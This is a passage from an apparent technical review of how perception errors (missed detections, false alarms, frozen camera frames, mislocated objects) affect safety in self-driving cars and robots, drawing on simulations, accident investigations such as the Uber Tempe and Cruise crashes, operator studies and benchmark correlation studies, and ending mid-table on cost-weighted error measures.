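A perception error model is a program that takes the true list of objects in a simulated scene and adds realistic mistakes. In *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles*, Piazzoni, Slavik and colleagues (2020) connected one to an open-source driving system and made the vehicle ahead drop out of the list at random. They separately controlled the overall share of time the vehicle was detected and the average length of each gap in detection. They argue that the worst case, such as losing track of an object for a long interval, may matter more than the average error.

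The dropouts follow a Markov chain with two states, detected and lost. Let p be the chance per frame that a detected object becomes lost, and q the chance that a lost object returns. Then

share of frames detected = q/(p + q), and average gap = 1/q frames.

Two hypothetical detectors, A and B, both run at 10 frames per second and detect an object 90% of the time. In each frame, p is the chance of losing a detected object and q is the chance of recovering a lost one. Detector A has q = 0.5 and p = 0.056, so its gaps last 0.2 s on average. Detector B has q = 0.05 and p = 0.0056, so its gaps last 2 s on average. A loses the object about 30 times a minute, but a gap of more than a second occurs only about once in half an hour. B loses the object only about three times a minute, but nearly two of those gaps last more than a second. Both get the same per-frame score, but a car that needs to start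 braking within a second would be fairly safe with A and regularly in danger with B.

The later version of the model, in *PEM* (Piazzoni, Cherian and colleagues, 2023), learned these probabilities from recorded drives, with separate values for each zone around the car and each level of occlusion. It also added position errors. The researchers ran three driving scenarios 500 times for each of three sensor set-ups. With lidar, alone or combined with other sensors, the car always stayed more than a metre from the obstacle. With only a camera, it came within a metre in 99.2% of runs with a jaywalking pedestrian and 61.6% of runs behind a slower vehicle.

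The pedestrian result shows that duration isn't the only factor. The camera detected the pedestrian about as often as the other sensors did, but located the pedestrian so inaccurately that the driving software didn't predict a collision. When the scenario had both a slower vehicle and a pedestrian, the camera-only car did better (59.0% of runs within a metre) because the extra obstacle made it drive more slowly. The model only alters objects that exist and can't generate phantom ones, so these experiments don't measure the effects of false alarms.

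Correlation over time also weakens the safety calculation by Ravichandran and colleagues described earlier, in which three independent looks all miss 1.6% of the time. If the first look still has a 25% chance of missing, but each look after a miss has a 60% chance of missing too, all three miss in 0.25 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 9% of cases. That is close to the 10% that the target allows, although the detection rate per look hasn't changed.

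### Missed and needless braking on the same routes

*Check Your Blind Spots* by Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) counts both errors on the same routes in a closed-loop experiment. A program steered a simulated car along 155 routes, each with three random variations of the traffic, and a simple braking controller acted on the perception system's output. The perception systems all used the same object detector but gave it different amounts of image detail.

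| Perception | Missed braking episodes per drive | Unnecessary hard braking per drive | Drives with a preventable collision (of 465) |
|---|---|---|---|
| True positions from the simulator | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Image 320 pixels wide | 0.44 | 4.25 | 7 |
| Image 512 pixels wide | 0.35 | 3.90 | 8 |
| Image 960 pixels wide | 0.33 | 3.97 | 5 |
| Full resolution | 0.32 | 4.77 | 6 |
| Low resolution plus selected close-ups | 0.28 | 3.07 | 2 |

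Few failures to brake ended in a crash. With the 960-pixel image, the car failed to brake in roughly 150 episodes where it should have, and it had five preventable collisions. Some of those episodes needed only gentle braking, and in others the danger may have passed by itself. Needless hard braking was about ten times as common as missed braking, though the needless count includes moments when gentle braking would have been right. Higher resolution didn't reliably help. Going from 960 pixels to full resolution left the number of misses almost unchanged and added nearly one needless hard braking per drive.

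However, the collision column can't show which error is worse, because Pham and colleagues did not count side or rear impacts as preventable collisions, and needless braking tends to cause rear impacts. They state that the experiment describes braking behaviour, not driving safety.

The system in the last row uses the planner to choose its close-ups. It inserts an imaginary object at each place ahead, and if the car would then act differently, it examines that part of the image in detail. It also re-examines the detections behind the current braking decision. Tests on recorded drives show that the first check reduces missed braking and the second reduces unnecessary braking. On one dataset, the system caught 67% of necessary braking episodes with the first check and 53% without it. The share of its braking that was necessary fell from 71% to 37% when the second check was removed.

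### A lost image and a frozen one

*Blackout vs. Freeze* (Suh, Han and colleagues, 2026) is the only experiment here with robot arms. It tested π0.5 and GR00T, a similar learned policy, on simulated tabletop tasks, either replacing one camera's image with a black frame or repeating the frame from the moment the fault began. There was no safety filter, so the results show what a nominal controller does with bad input. The table gives the results for π0.5 when the wrist camera failed at the start and the policy still had the arm's own position readings.

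| | Normal image | Black image | Frozen image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 95.3% | 21.3% | 0% |
| Time steps in contact with other objects | 2.0% | 1.4% | 19.5% |
| Episodes that moved another object over 2 cm | 2.0% | 5.3% | 42.7% |
| Episodes with sustained force above 100 N | 0% | 0% | 36.0% |
| Episodes with a joint over its speed limit | 0% | 0% | 38.0% |

Both the frozen image and the black image ruined the task, but the frozen image did far more physical damage. For the first second after the freeze, the arm moved almost exactly as it would have with a working camera. Between 2.5 and 4 seconds, the direction of its commands was almost unrelated to normal. A plausible explanation for the damage is that the policy treats the old image as current, so it keeps correcting for a gap between gripper and object that never seems to close, and pushes the arm into whatever is in the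 way. The average size of the commands was nearly the same under both faults, so the black image didn't do less damage simply because the arm moved less.

The black image did, however, lead to more drops. When the wrist camera failed after the gripper had closed, π0.5 dropped the object in 4.0% of episodes with a black image and 2.0% with a frozen one. Without the arm's position readings, the drop rate with a black image rose to 28.7%. For a robot holding a knife or a pan of hot soup, a drop could matter more than a bump.

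One attempted repair shows that a higher success rate can hide harm. Suh and colleagues replaced the policy's internal representation of the faulty image with an average from normal training images. When the camera overlooking the scene went black, this raised success from 22.7% to 64.7%, but it also raised the share of episodes in which the arm moved other objects from 6.7% to 13.3%. They suggest that the black image had been limiting the arm's movement, and that the replacement made the policy act as if the camera were working.

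In ten trials per condition on a real arm, π0.5 completed the task nine times when the scene camera's image was black and five times when it was frozen. Two of the nine successes involved contact with something other than the target. π0.5 never completed the task when the wrist camera's image was black or frozen. Frozen images brought the arm's joints closer to their limits in simulation but did not do so consistently on the real arm, so that part of the contrast is less certain.

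### What should carry over to constraints built by a VLM

The effect of the error's direction should carry over to robots because it follows from geometry, but the collision rates won't, because they depend on highway speeds and how hard a car can brake.

The duration of an error probably matters even more for VLMs. In Ravichandran and colleagues' system, a full cycle of VLM and grounding takes about 5.1 s, so one wrong answer lasts more than ten times as long as the gap that caused collisions on the highway. The risk is greatest for new or moving hazards, because a fixed hazard already in the map usually stays there after one wrong answer.

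The rule of waiting for three detections doesn't transfer well to VLMs. Waiting takes a car a fraction of a second, but three VLM answers take about 15 s, during which a robot moving at 0.35 m/s travels more than 5 m. It would be better to add a constraint after one detection and remove it only after several clear answers. This would cause more false alarms, and they may last longer than the phantoms in the driving experiments. A VLM that overreacts to a harmless object that looks dangerous is likely to do so again in the next image, so repeated detections are weak evidence that the hazard is real.

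The harm from a false alarm depends on where the robot is. A slow robot that stops for a nonexistent obstacle in an empty corridor loses time, but one that stops in a forklift aisle can cause a collision, much like a car that brakes in the middle of an intersection.

Late constraints differ from missing ones in the same way that frozen images differ from lost ones. Software can detect that a VLM has returned nothing and stop the robot, but it can't tell an old answer from a current one unless it checks when the image was taken. A frozen camera is even more dangerous if the filter and the nominal controller share it, because the controller may start to move the robot erratically just when the filter's map has stopped updating.

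None of these experiments swaps one spatial rule for another, such as "around" for "above". Most of the errors they study concern whether an object exists and where it is. The missing test would be fairly easy to run, because Ravichandran and colleagues already have a condition in which correct rules replace the VLM's answers. Starting from those rules, a researcher could delete one constraint, shift it by half a metre, change its relation or delay it by one cycle, and repeat the same runs for each change.

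## What accidents and operator studies show about misses and false alarms

In most of the earlier experiments, missed hazards led to collisions and false alarms caused delays, except where a car braked unnecessarily in the middle of an intersection. This section uses two self-driving car collisions, a death at a South Korean packing plant and a laboratory study of human operators to check whether the same pattern holds outside a simulator. None of them involved a VLM, so they can show what happens after a perception error but not how often a VLM would make one.

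### A delay meant to limit false alarms

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself at about 44 mph, with a human operator in the driver's seat. In *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, used the car's logs to reconstruct the last seconds before the crash.

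Radar detected the pedestrian 5.6 s before impact and the software tracked her until the crash, but its label for her kept changing.

| Time before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 s | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 s | Unknown object | Stationary, outside the car's path |
| 4.2 s | Vehicle | Stationary, outside the car's path |
| 3.9 s | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 s | Switches between vehicle and unknown | Switches between stationary and along the next lane |
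| 2.6 s | Bicycle | Stationary, outside the car's path |
| 2.5 s | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 s | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 s | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

Each time the label changed, the software discarded the record of where she had been, so it usually assumed that she was standing still. When a label lasted long enough, the software predicted that she would travel along the lane, as a vehicle or bicycle normally does, but she was walking across it. The software could predict a crossing away from a crosswalk only for someone it had consistently labelled a pedestrian, and it never gave her that label. The simulated controller in the tests by Ganiuly and colleagues had a similar weakness.

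Uber's software recognised an emergency 1.2 s before impact but, by design, delayed braking for one second. Uber told investigators that it added the delay because it was concerned that false alarms could make the car brake or swerve violently when there was no need. The delay was meant to give the software time to check the hazard or the operator time to take over, but the car did not alert the operator when the delay began.

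A second rule applied after the delay. The car would brake to prevent the collision if it could do so within the system's braking limits. Otherwise, it would sound an alert and slow down gradually, even though hard braking would have softened the impact. The alert came 0.2 s before the car hit her at 39 mph.

The logged speeds allow a rough estimate of how much these rules mattered. When the software recognised the emergency, the car was about 22 m from the point of impact and moving at 19.3 m/s. At the system's maximum braking of 7 m/s², it needed about 27 m to stop. Full braking from that moment would have cut the impact speed to about 17 mph. But the system also limited how quickly braking could build up, to 5 m/s³, so full braking would have taken 1.4 s to reach and the car would still have hit her at more than 30 mph. Removing only the one-second delay would have reduced the impact speed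 even less, because the system would still not have braked hard just to make a crash less severe.

Volvo, which made the car, had fitted automatic emergency braking, but Uber switched it off whenever its own software was driving. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's walk. Its system would have started braking 1.4 s before impact, only 0.2 s earlier than Uber's software recognised the emergency. In 17 variations the car missed her because slowing gave her time to get clear, and in the other three it hit her at under 10 mph. Volvo assumed ideal sensors, so the result is optimistic, but it suggests that braking hard at once could have saved her even when the emergency was recognised very late.

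The NTSB accepted that a short delay may be reasonable in a system that is still under development and prone to false alarms. But it criticized the combination of the delay and the lack of braking when a crash was unavoidable, which removed a layer of protection. It named the operator as the probable cause. She was looking down at her phone and had only about a second left to respond when she looked up, while an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds.

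After the crash, Uber phased out the delay and reported no increase in hard braking for false emergencies. But it had also lowered its top test speed from 45 mph to 25 mph, so the result doesn't show whether such braking would have increased at the original speed.

Uber's delay resembles the three-frame rule that Ganiuly and colleagues tested, but it used up most of the time left before the crash. A safer design would slow the car while it checks, as Ganiuly and colleagues' other remedy did. In Tempe, the label had been unstable for about four seconds before the software recognised an emergency, which was enough time to slow down.

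### Pulling over with a person under the car

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman in a crosswalk and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise. The taxi hit her at 18.6 mph, stopped for less than a tenth of a second, then dragged her about 20 feet (6 m) at up to 7.7 mph. Fortune (2024) reported that the dragging caused severe injuries.

Cruise (2024) filed an investigation report with California regulators that includes an analysis by Exponent, an engineering firm Cruise hired. After a collision, the taxi's software estimated which side of the car had been hit and responded accordingly. It would make an emergency stop and stay put after a frontal collision with a person, but pull over to the outermost lane, out of the way of traffic, after a less severe side impact.

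The software located the impact using the position of the object it had been tracking just before contact. The woman was lying in front of the car, where the roof lidar's view was largely blocked, and only her raised leg, bent out towards the next lane, was visible. The software therefore placed her at the car's side and started to pull the car over.

Exponent found that the label did not affect this second movement, because the software responded to anything that wasn't a vehicle as if it were a pedestrian. The error was only in the location. A map error made it worse: the taxi was already in the outermost lane and should have counted as pulled over, but the map showed the edge of that lane in the wrong place.

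The software also failed to detect the mistake once the car was moving. The woman's feet and lower legs stayed visible to a left-side camera, but the software detected them only briefly and never tracked them. The car made its final stop 8.8 s after it first hit her, and only because one rear wheel was turning at a different speed from the others, which the software treated as a fault.

Exponent used data supplied by its client, Cruise, so its analysis is less independent than the one in Tempe. Even so, it reached a conclusion unfavourable to Cruise, that an alert human driver would have felt the impact and not driven on. It also found that a human driver would probably not have avoided the first impact, because the woman landed in the taxi's lane only 0.78 s before the taxi hit her. The dragging is therefore the part of the accident that better perception could most clearly have prevented.

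The collision was real, so this was not a false alarm. It shows that a cautious manoeuvre can injure someone if the software is wrong about where that person is. In its recall filing with NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, Cruise said that after hitting a pedestrian who is low on the ground in its path, a car might pull over when it should stay still.

A similar risk exists when a filter pushes a robot out of a false keep-out region, because an undetected person is most likely to be close to the robot's body, where its cameras cover least. A designer could require a fresh check of that space before any escape movement and keep the robot still if the check fails. But staying still doesn't help if an arm is already pressing someone against a surface. The right fallback depends on what is touching the robot and what is approaching it, and the robot has to perceive both correctly.

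### The worker and the box

In November 2023, an industrial robot in Goseong, South Korea, pressed a man against a conveyor belt and killed him. He worked for a company that installs such robots and had come to check that the machine was working properly. The Korea Times (2023), citing the Yonhap news agency and police, reported that the robot had apparently misidentified him as one of the boxes of peppers it was stacking.

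Police soon gave a different account. In CBS News' *Industrial robot crushes worker to death* (2023), an unnamed police official said it was "clearly not" a case of a robot confusing a human with a box. Security footage indicated that the man had moved near the robot holding a box, which had probably triggered the sensors. Kim's Associated Press story, *An industrial robot crushed a worker to death*, reports that police thought human error was more likely than a machine fault. All these accounts date from the first days of the investigation and don't settle the cause.

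If the later account is right, the sensors detected the box correctly. The robot was programmed to pick up boxes and apparently had no way to recognise a person holding one. The accident illustrates a missed hazard better than a misclassification, because the robot acted as if nobody was there.

More capable robots could fail in the same way. The robot arm filters described earlier exempt the object the arm is about to grasp. If a person is holding that object, a correct exemption for the object also lets the gripper reach the person's hands. The filter needs a separate constraint for the person that takes priority over the exemption where the two overlap.

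### Why accident reports can't give rates

Accident investigations follow harm, so they leave out a false alarm that wasted ten minutes or a missed hazard that the robot happened to avoid. Accident reports on the simulated drives by Pham and colleagues would have covered the few preventable collisions but none of the many missed braking episodes that ended safely.

Uber's records show that its test cars had 37 crashes and other incidents while driving themselves between September 2016 and March 2018, not counting the Tempe crash. Other vehicles hit the test cars in 33 of these, 25 times from behind. Needless braking could explain that pattern, but so could drivers running into cars stopped at traffic lights, and NTSB doesn't give the causes. To judge whether false alarms raised the risk, an investigator would need to know how often the cars braked needlessly and how often drivers hit them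 from behind when they hadn't braked needlessly.

Mileage is only weak evidence of how often perception errors injure pedestrians. According to Cruise, the San Francisco collision was the first pedestrian injury involving its cars in over five million miles. At 95% confidence, a first injury after five million miles is compatible with a true rate between about one per 1.4 million miles and one per 200 million. The figure also includes pedestrian injuries to which perception errors did not contribute.

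### How people respond to frequent errors

In many workplaces, a person supervises the robot, and how well they step in depends on which errors they have come to expect. *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2006) tested this with 32 students. They used a joystick to keep a drifting target centred while watching a hard-to-read gauge for values outside a safe range. Some had an automated alarm to help them, and others had no help.

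The gauge went out of range in 40 of the 80 scored trials. One aid caught all 40 failures but raised an alarm in 32 of the 40 normal trials. Another never raised a false alarm but missed 32 of the 40 failures. Both aids were right in 60% of trials. The students knew which kind of error to expect. The table also gives d′, a measure of how well people told failures from normal readings (higher is better).

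| Aid | Average time to report a failure | d′ |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.82 s | 3.03 |
| Always right | 0.42 s | 3.20 |
| Frequent false alarms | 1.91 s | 2.04 |
| Frequent misses | 0.88 s | 2.61 |

Students whose aid caught every failure but often gave false alarms were slower and less accurate than students with no aid. Even when an alarm was real, they took 1.69 s to respond, compared with 0.37 s for students whose aid often missed failures. Dixon and colleagues infer that the students were checking the gauge before they believed the alarm. If a person supervising a robot responded 1.3 s later, a robot moving at 0.5 m/s would travel about 65 cm further.

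The false alarms also hurt tracking when the aid was silent. In quiet periods, these students tracked the target worse than students with a perfect aid, probably because they were watching the gauge, even though their aid never missed a failure and they had no need to check. Frequent misses also hurt tracking, and the difference between the false-alarm and miss groups was not statistically significant.

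The students with the miss-prone aid overlooked only 5% of the failures that the aid missed. This doesn't show that misses are the lesser problem in a workplace, because failures occurred in half of the trials, which gave the students constant practice at catching them, and a miss cost them at most part of a bonus. In Tempe, by contrast, the operator had completed the same route 73 times with the car driving itself, and she looked down 23 times in the last three minutes before the crash. Research that the NTSB cites found that people are worse at noticing failures when automation rarely fails.

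Real hazards are also rarer than the failures in the experiment, which makes alarms less believable. In the experiment, 56% of the alarms from the aid prone to false alarms were correct (40 of 72). If only 5% of trials had contained a failure, about 6% of its alarms would have been correct. With so few genuine alarms, people might take even longer to respond, or stop responding. The experiment had only eight students in each group, and the researchers excluded one student, so the direction of the effect matters more than the exact response times.

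People can't ignore a safety filter the way they can ignore an alarm. If it keeps stopping the robot for harmless objects, they will be tempted to switch it off, and while it is off it misses every hazard. In an invented example, one filter catches 95% of hazards but workers turn it off for a fifth of the working day, while another catches 80% and stays on. If hazards are spread evenly over the day, the first catches 76% overall and the second 80%. The gap would widen if workers switched the first filter off mainly in crowded areas, where false alarms and real hazards are both more common.

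There is less evidence that workers disable a safeguard that stops too often than that they respond slowly to alarms, because neither the experiment nor the accident investigations measured how often workers disable one. Uber did switch off Volvo's automatic braking, but because the two companies' radars could interfere with each other and the brakes had no rule for which system's commands came first. After the crash, engineers changed the frequency of Uber's radars and set an order of priority, and both systems then ran together.

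## Whether benchmark scores predict collisions

Accident reports cover only cases that ended in harm. Benchmarks count thousands of perception errors, usually without any collisions, and are quick to run. In *On Offline Evaluation of 3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving*, Schreier, Renz and colleagues (2023) needed about four minutes to score an object detector on recorded data and three days to test it in simulated traffic. If such scores predicted collisions, a developer could pick the VLM for a safety filter from a leaderboard, but researchers disagree about whether they do. Almost all the evidence comes from simulated cars, with a little from drones.

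### How a high score can coexist with missed hazards

Jagnandan, Haile and colleagues (2026), in *Time-to-Collision Based Dynamic Obstacle Avoidance Using Pretrained Vision Models for Robots*, tested collision warnings on recordings from a Spot robot in forests and city streets. Their software, which doesn't use a VLM, estimates depth from an ordinary camera and tracks points in the scene over five frames. It then divides each point's distance by its closing speed to get a time to collision. They counted a frame as dangerous if the time to collision based on laser measurements was less than one second.

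| | Software warns | Software doesn't warn |
|---|---|---|
| Collision less than 1 s away | 185 | 297 |
| No such collision | 190 | 39,913 |

The software classified 98.80% of the frames correctly but missed 62% of the dangerous ones. Software that never warned would have scored slightly higher, at 98.81%.

The misses are less alarming when counted by obstacle rather than by frame. The software flagged 20 of the 22 obstacles in at least one frame, and one warning may be enough to start an evasive move. But an obstacle counts as flagged even if the only warning came too late for the robot to react. It's unclear from recorded data whether the warnings would have prevented collisions, because no robot acted on them. In many of the missed frames, the software had no estimate because it hadn't tracked any point on the obstacle for five frames in a row. Requiring fewer frames produced many more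 false alarms and barely reduced the misses.

The one-second limit is also the same for every robot. At Spot's usual speed of 1 m/s, it leaves one metre to stop. If a robot carrying a pan of soup at the same speed can brake at only 0.4 m/s², it needs 1.25 m and would hit the obstacle even if the warning came exactly on time. The software's score would still be the same for both robots.

Detection benchmarks usually score detectors by average precision, the area under the curve of precision against recall as the detector's confidence threshold varies. The score therefore averages over many thresholds, whereas a robot runs on one. It also doesn't account for where the errors are. Philion, Kar and Fidler (2020) point out in *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics* that missing a parked car far away lowers a detector's score as much as missing a car that brakes just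 ahead.

The direction of an error matters too. Zhang, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *AirPlayground*, compared the path a drone's policy predicted with an expert's path at 180 moments when the simulated drone passed an obstacle. The drone hit the obstacle in 37.2% of cases where the prediction reduced the clearance and 13.1% of cases where it increased the clearance, although the average prediction error was about the same (8.4 and 8.8 cm). Across seven policies, the average error had a rank correlation of only 0.18 with the collision rate. (A rank correlation is 1 if two measures rank the systems in the same order, 0 if the rankings are unrelated and −1 if one reverses the other.) These are errors in the drone's intended motion, not in what it perceived, but direction also matters when a keep-out region is misplaced.

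### Scoring a detector by its effect on the plan

Philion and colleagues proposed a score that counts only errors that change what the car would do. They trained a planner on recorded human driving to predict where a car will be over the next few seconds, given the objects around it. They run it once with the true objects and once with the detector's objects, and measure how far the two predictions differ:

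PKL = Σ D_KL( p(x | true objects) ‖ p(x | detected objects) ),

where x is the car's position at a future moment, p is the planner's probability for that position, and the sum runs over the future moments. D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the sum of p·ln(p/q) over all positions, where q is the probability based on the detected objects. A perfect detector scores zero, and higher is worse.

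As an invented example, suppose the planner considers only stopping and driving on. A child is in the road, and with the true objects the planner gives stopping a probability of 90%. If the detector misses the child, that probability falls to 10%, and the divergence is 0.9·ln 9 − 0.1·ln 9, or about 1.76. If the detector instead misses a car in a nearby car park, the plan doesn't change and the divergence is zero.

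Now suppose the road is empty and the detector reports a child who isn't there. The probability of stopping rises from 10% to 90%, and the divergence is again 1.76. PKL finds the errors that affect motion, but it doesn't separate harmful errors from those that cause needless stops. When Philion and colleagues ranked a leading detector's mistakes, most of those with the worst PKL scores included phantom objects close to the car.

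In 75 scenes where PKL and a standard benchmark score ranked two sets of detection errors differently, crowd workers judged which set was more dangerous. Their choice matched PKL's in 79% of 730 answers. This supports the idea that errors on the car's path matter more, although some workers' comments suggest they misunderstood the task.

*The efficacy of Neural Planning Metrics* (Guo, Caesar and colleagues, 2020) used PKL to re-score the entries to the detection challenge of nuScenes, a public set of driving recordings. PKL and average precision ranked the full set of entries almost identically, with a correlation of 0.93, but the correlation fell to 0.47 among the competitive entries, those with an average precision above 0.45. Both scores separate poor detectors from good ones, but they often rank the good ones differently, and a developer usually has to choose among good ones.

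The two measures also diverge by type of scene. At night, one detector's average precision fell from 0.53 to 0.37, but its PKL improved from 0.77 to 0.30, possibly because there was less traffic to plan around. The re-scoring compares offline scores without any driving, so it can't show which measure is the better guide to safety. It also uses the median PKL over all moments to limit the effect of outliers, but the outliers may matter most for safety.

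### The strongest evidence for ordinary scores

Schreier and colleagues trained eight designs of laser-based object detector and saved each one after 36 and 72 hours of training, which gave them 16 detectors to test in simulated driving. Each detector supplied the object list for the same planner on 36 routes of about 1.5 km in heavy traffic. They then correlated the detectors' offline scores with the number of collisions and with the Driving Score, which is the share of the route completed multiplied by penalties for collisions and traffic violations.

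| Offline measure | Correlation with Driving Score | Correlation with number of collisions |
|---|---|---|
| nuScenes Detection Score | 0.85 | 0.91 |
| Average precision | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| Average change in the planned path | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| Change in the path's end point | 0.70 | 0.65 |

(The signs are dropped, so a higher number always means a closer link. The nuScenes Detection Score combines average precision with errors in position, size, heading and speed.)

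Ordinary detection scores tracked collisions closely, and did so better than planner-centred measures. This directly challenges the argument for planner-centred scoring. The set-up is also cleaner than most, because only the detector changed between tests.

The clean set-up also limits how far the result generalizes. The planner, PlanT, was a neural network that received the true lane and traffic-light data from the simulator, so detection errors were almost the only thing that could go wrong. Schreier and colleagues warn that another planner might rely on different cues. They also computed each detector's offline scores on logs from its own test drives, so the scores reflected the situations its driving had led to. A public benchmark uses recordings of other drives.

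The detectors probably differed widely in quality too, since half of them were only half trained. Two measures can agree closely over a wide range of quality but much less among the best systems, as they did for the re-scored nuScenes entries. With only sixteen detectors, the correlations are also very uncertain. By a standard approximation, a correlation of 0.90 could reflect a true value between about 0.74 and 0.97, and one of 0.77 a true value between about 0.44 and 0.92.

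The comparison did not include PKL. The two planner-centred measures it did include are distances between planned paths, so they treat a half-metre shift towards a pedestrian the same as one into an empty lane. The result is evidence against those two measures, and only indirectly against planner-centred scoring in general.

When Schreier and colleagues gave nearby objects more weight in average precision, its correlation with the number of collisions rose to 0.955, making it the best predictor of collisions. But its correlation with the Driving Score, which measures overall driving, fell. They explain that this weighting rewards cautious systems, which complete less of the route.

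### Total scores and collision scores

Later studies score the planned path instead of the detected objects, and their results are less consistent. Aich, Kulkarni and Ohn-Bar (2025), in *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving*, tested 82 variants of a driving network on the same 36 routes. Two steering-error measures that earlier work had recommended had correlations of only 0.22 and 0.56 with the Driving Score. A measure that gave more weight to moments when the network was uncertain reached 0.69. They argue that recorded drives are almost entirely uneventful, so the average error is a poor measure of performance in the rare moments when a collision is possible.

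Improving a benchmark score can make a car less safe. In *Beyond the Benchmark*, Zhu, Qu and colleagues (2026) trained a released driving planner further on a standard offline driving score. The score rose from 0.698 to 0.809, but the collision rate in closed-loop tests also rose, from 4.4% to 12.2%. The offline score measures the whole predicted path, while the car follows only the first part before it plans again. A small speed error at the start of the path barely affects the score, yet the car repeats it with every new plan. When the researchers trained the planner on the motion the car would carry out, the success rate rose to 95.2%, from 82.2% for the released planner.

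Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, compared published results for eight driving systems on two benchmarks. NAVSIM is an offline benchmark that checks a four-second plan against recorded traffic, which doesn't react to the car. Bench2Drive is a closed-loop benchmark with 220 short simulated routes. NAVSIM's total score is

NC × DAC × (5·TTC + 2·C + 5·EP)/12,

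where NC stands for no at-fault collision, DAC for staying on the drivable area, TTC for time to collision, C for comfort and EP for progress along the route.

The total score had a rank correlation of 0.90 with the closed-loop Driving Score, compared with 0.83 for progress alone and 0.45 for the collision sub-score. The study didn't correlate the collision sub-score with the number of collisions, so it doesn't show whether that sub-score predicts crashes.

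The Driving Score combines harm and lost progress in one number. On Bench2Drive, hitting another vehicle multiplies a route's score by 0.6. A car that finishes the route but hits a vehicle scores 60, and so does a car that stops after 60% of the route without hitting anything. So it is not surprising that progress is the best single predictor.

The correlation of 0.45 is also not statistically significant, since with eight systems a rank correlation has to reach about 0.74. It depends heavily on one system, SafeDrive, which had the best collision sub-score but came fifth on the Driving Score. Without SafeDrive, the correlation rises to about 0.67. Wang, Jiang and colleagues attribute SafeDrive's low rank to penalties for driving too slowly, but this is doubtful because they also state that the scoring protocol they used reports slow driving separately from the Driving Score.

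The collision sub-scores ranged from 97.8 to 99.5 out of 100, so the points lost to collisions differed more than fourfold, from 0.5 to 2.2. Such large relative differences in harm look like noise when every system scores about 98.

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *iPad*, compared 20 versions of one driving model saved late in its training. The total offline score and the progress sub-score correlated positively with closed-loop results, but the collision and time-to-collision sub-scores correlated negatively. The researchers suggest this is because the offline test's recorded traffic doesn't react to the car, as other vehicles do in a closed-loop test. Versions saved so late in training probably differ little from one another, so chance may explain some of these negative correlations. Comfort also correlated negatively, which the researchers attribute to the many hazards in Bench2Drive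 that require hard braking.

### Why both sides can be right

Differences in what the studies varied between systems and what they counted as success explain much of their disagreement. Schreier and colleagues changed only the detector, included weak ones, and found that better detection went with fewer collisions. The studies that found weak or reversed correlations mostly compared complete driving systems or similar versions of one system. In those comparisons, differences in planning can outweigh small differences in benchmark scores.

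A score can also rank systems well by overall driving but predict rare harm poorly. Suppose robot A completes 95% of its route on average and hits something in 1% of runs, while robot B completes 90% and hits something in 0.2%. With the 0.6 penalty, A scores about 94.6 and B about 89.9. An offline test that ranked A first would match the Driving Score ranking, although A hits something in five times as many runs.

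Rare harm is also hard to measure directly in closed-loop tests. If one system collides in 2% of runs and another in 4%, a test needs roughly 1,100 runs of each to detect the difference four times out of five. On Bench2Drive's 220 routes, the two systems would collide about four and nine times on average, close enough that chance could reverse their order.

Offline scores are therefore reasonable for discarding poor detectors, but they are much weaker evidence of which of two good detectors is safer, especially if only a total score is available.

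### The missing evidence on vision-language models

No published study seems to score several VLMs on images, let each one build the constraints for the same safety filter, and compare the scores with the resulting collisions. Farooq and colleagues list closed-loop tests of their robot monitors as future work. Tabbara and colleagues tested eleven models on images, but none of those models built constraints in the closed-loop runs. Ravichandran and colleagues have both an image score and closed-loop results for the VLM they chose, but one model isn't enough to tell whether image scores correlate with collisions.

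The nearest result comes from reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error. *Seeing Before Colliding* (2026) describes agents that were penalized during training whenever a vision-language model, CLIP, predicted danger. Replacing CLIP with a model about 80 times larger made the agents over-cautious without any measurable gain in safety. Their reward fell from 48.4 to 8.2 because the larger model's danger signal was more conservative. Their safety cost was 45.5 with the larger model and 30.5 with CLIP, a difference that could easily be due to chance. This evidence is indirect, because the study compared models of different sizes rather than different benchmark scores, and used the danger signal as a training penalty rather than a filter constraint.

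Benchmarks for robots that follow spoken or written directions are even less useful for predicting collisions. According to *Successful but Unsafe* (2026), their standard scores measure whether the robot reached the goal, how efficient its path was and how closely it followed a reference route, but not whether it hit anything. A robot can therefore get a perfect success score even if it scrapes along a wall on the way to the right room.

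## Measures that weight a missed hazard above a false alarm

Combining missed hazards and false alarms in one score requires a price for each, even if the people who designed the score never chose one. The expected cost per case makes those prices explicit:

p·(miss rate)·C_miss + (1 − p)·(false-alarm rate)·C_false

Here p is the prevalence of hazards, and C_miss and C_false are the losses from one missed hazard and one false alarm. Which of two models has the lower expected loss depends only on their error rates, p and the ratio C_miss/C_false.

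### When a cautious model is worth its false alarms

In the arm-contact test by Tabbara and colleagues, Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 missed 43.6% of violations and flagged 4.8% of safe frames, while RoboBrain2.0-32B missed 14.4% and flagged 64.4%. If each model judged 1,000 frames, 10 of them hazardous, Gemini would miss about 4.4 hazards and raise 48 false alarms, and RoboBrain would miss 1.4 and raise 638. RoboBrain would catch about 2.9 more hazards but raise 590 more false alarms, so it is the better choice only if one miss is worse than about 202 false alarms.

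With 500 hazardous moments out of 1,000, RoboBrain avoids 146 misses for 298 extra false alarms, and the break-even ratio is only about 2. In general, for these two models,

break-even cost ratio = 2.04·(1 − p)/p,

where 2.04 is the gap between their false-alarm rates (59.6 points) divided by the gap between their miss rates (29.2 points).

The robot recordings that Farooq and colleagues labelled show how much p varies between workplaces. The table applies the formula to the share of unsafe frames in each set, assuming that each model's error rates stay the same.

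| Setting | Share of moments that are hazardous | Break-even cost ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced test set | 50% | 2 |
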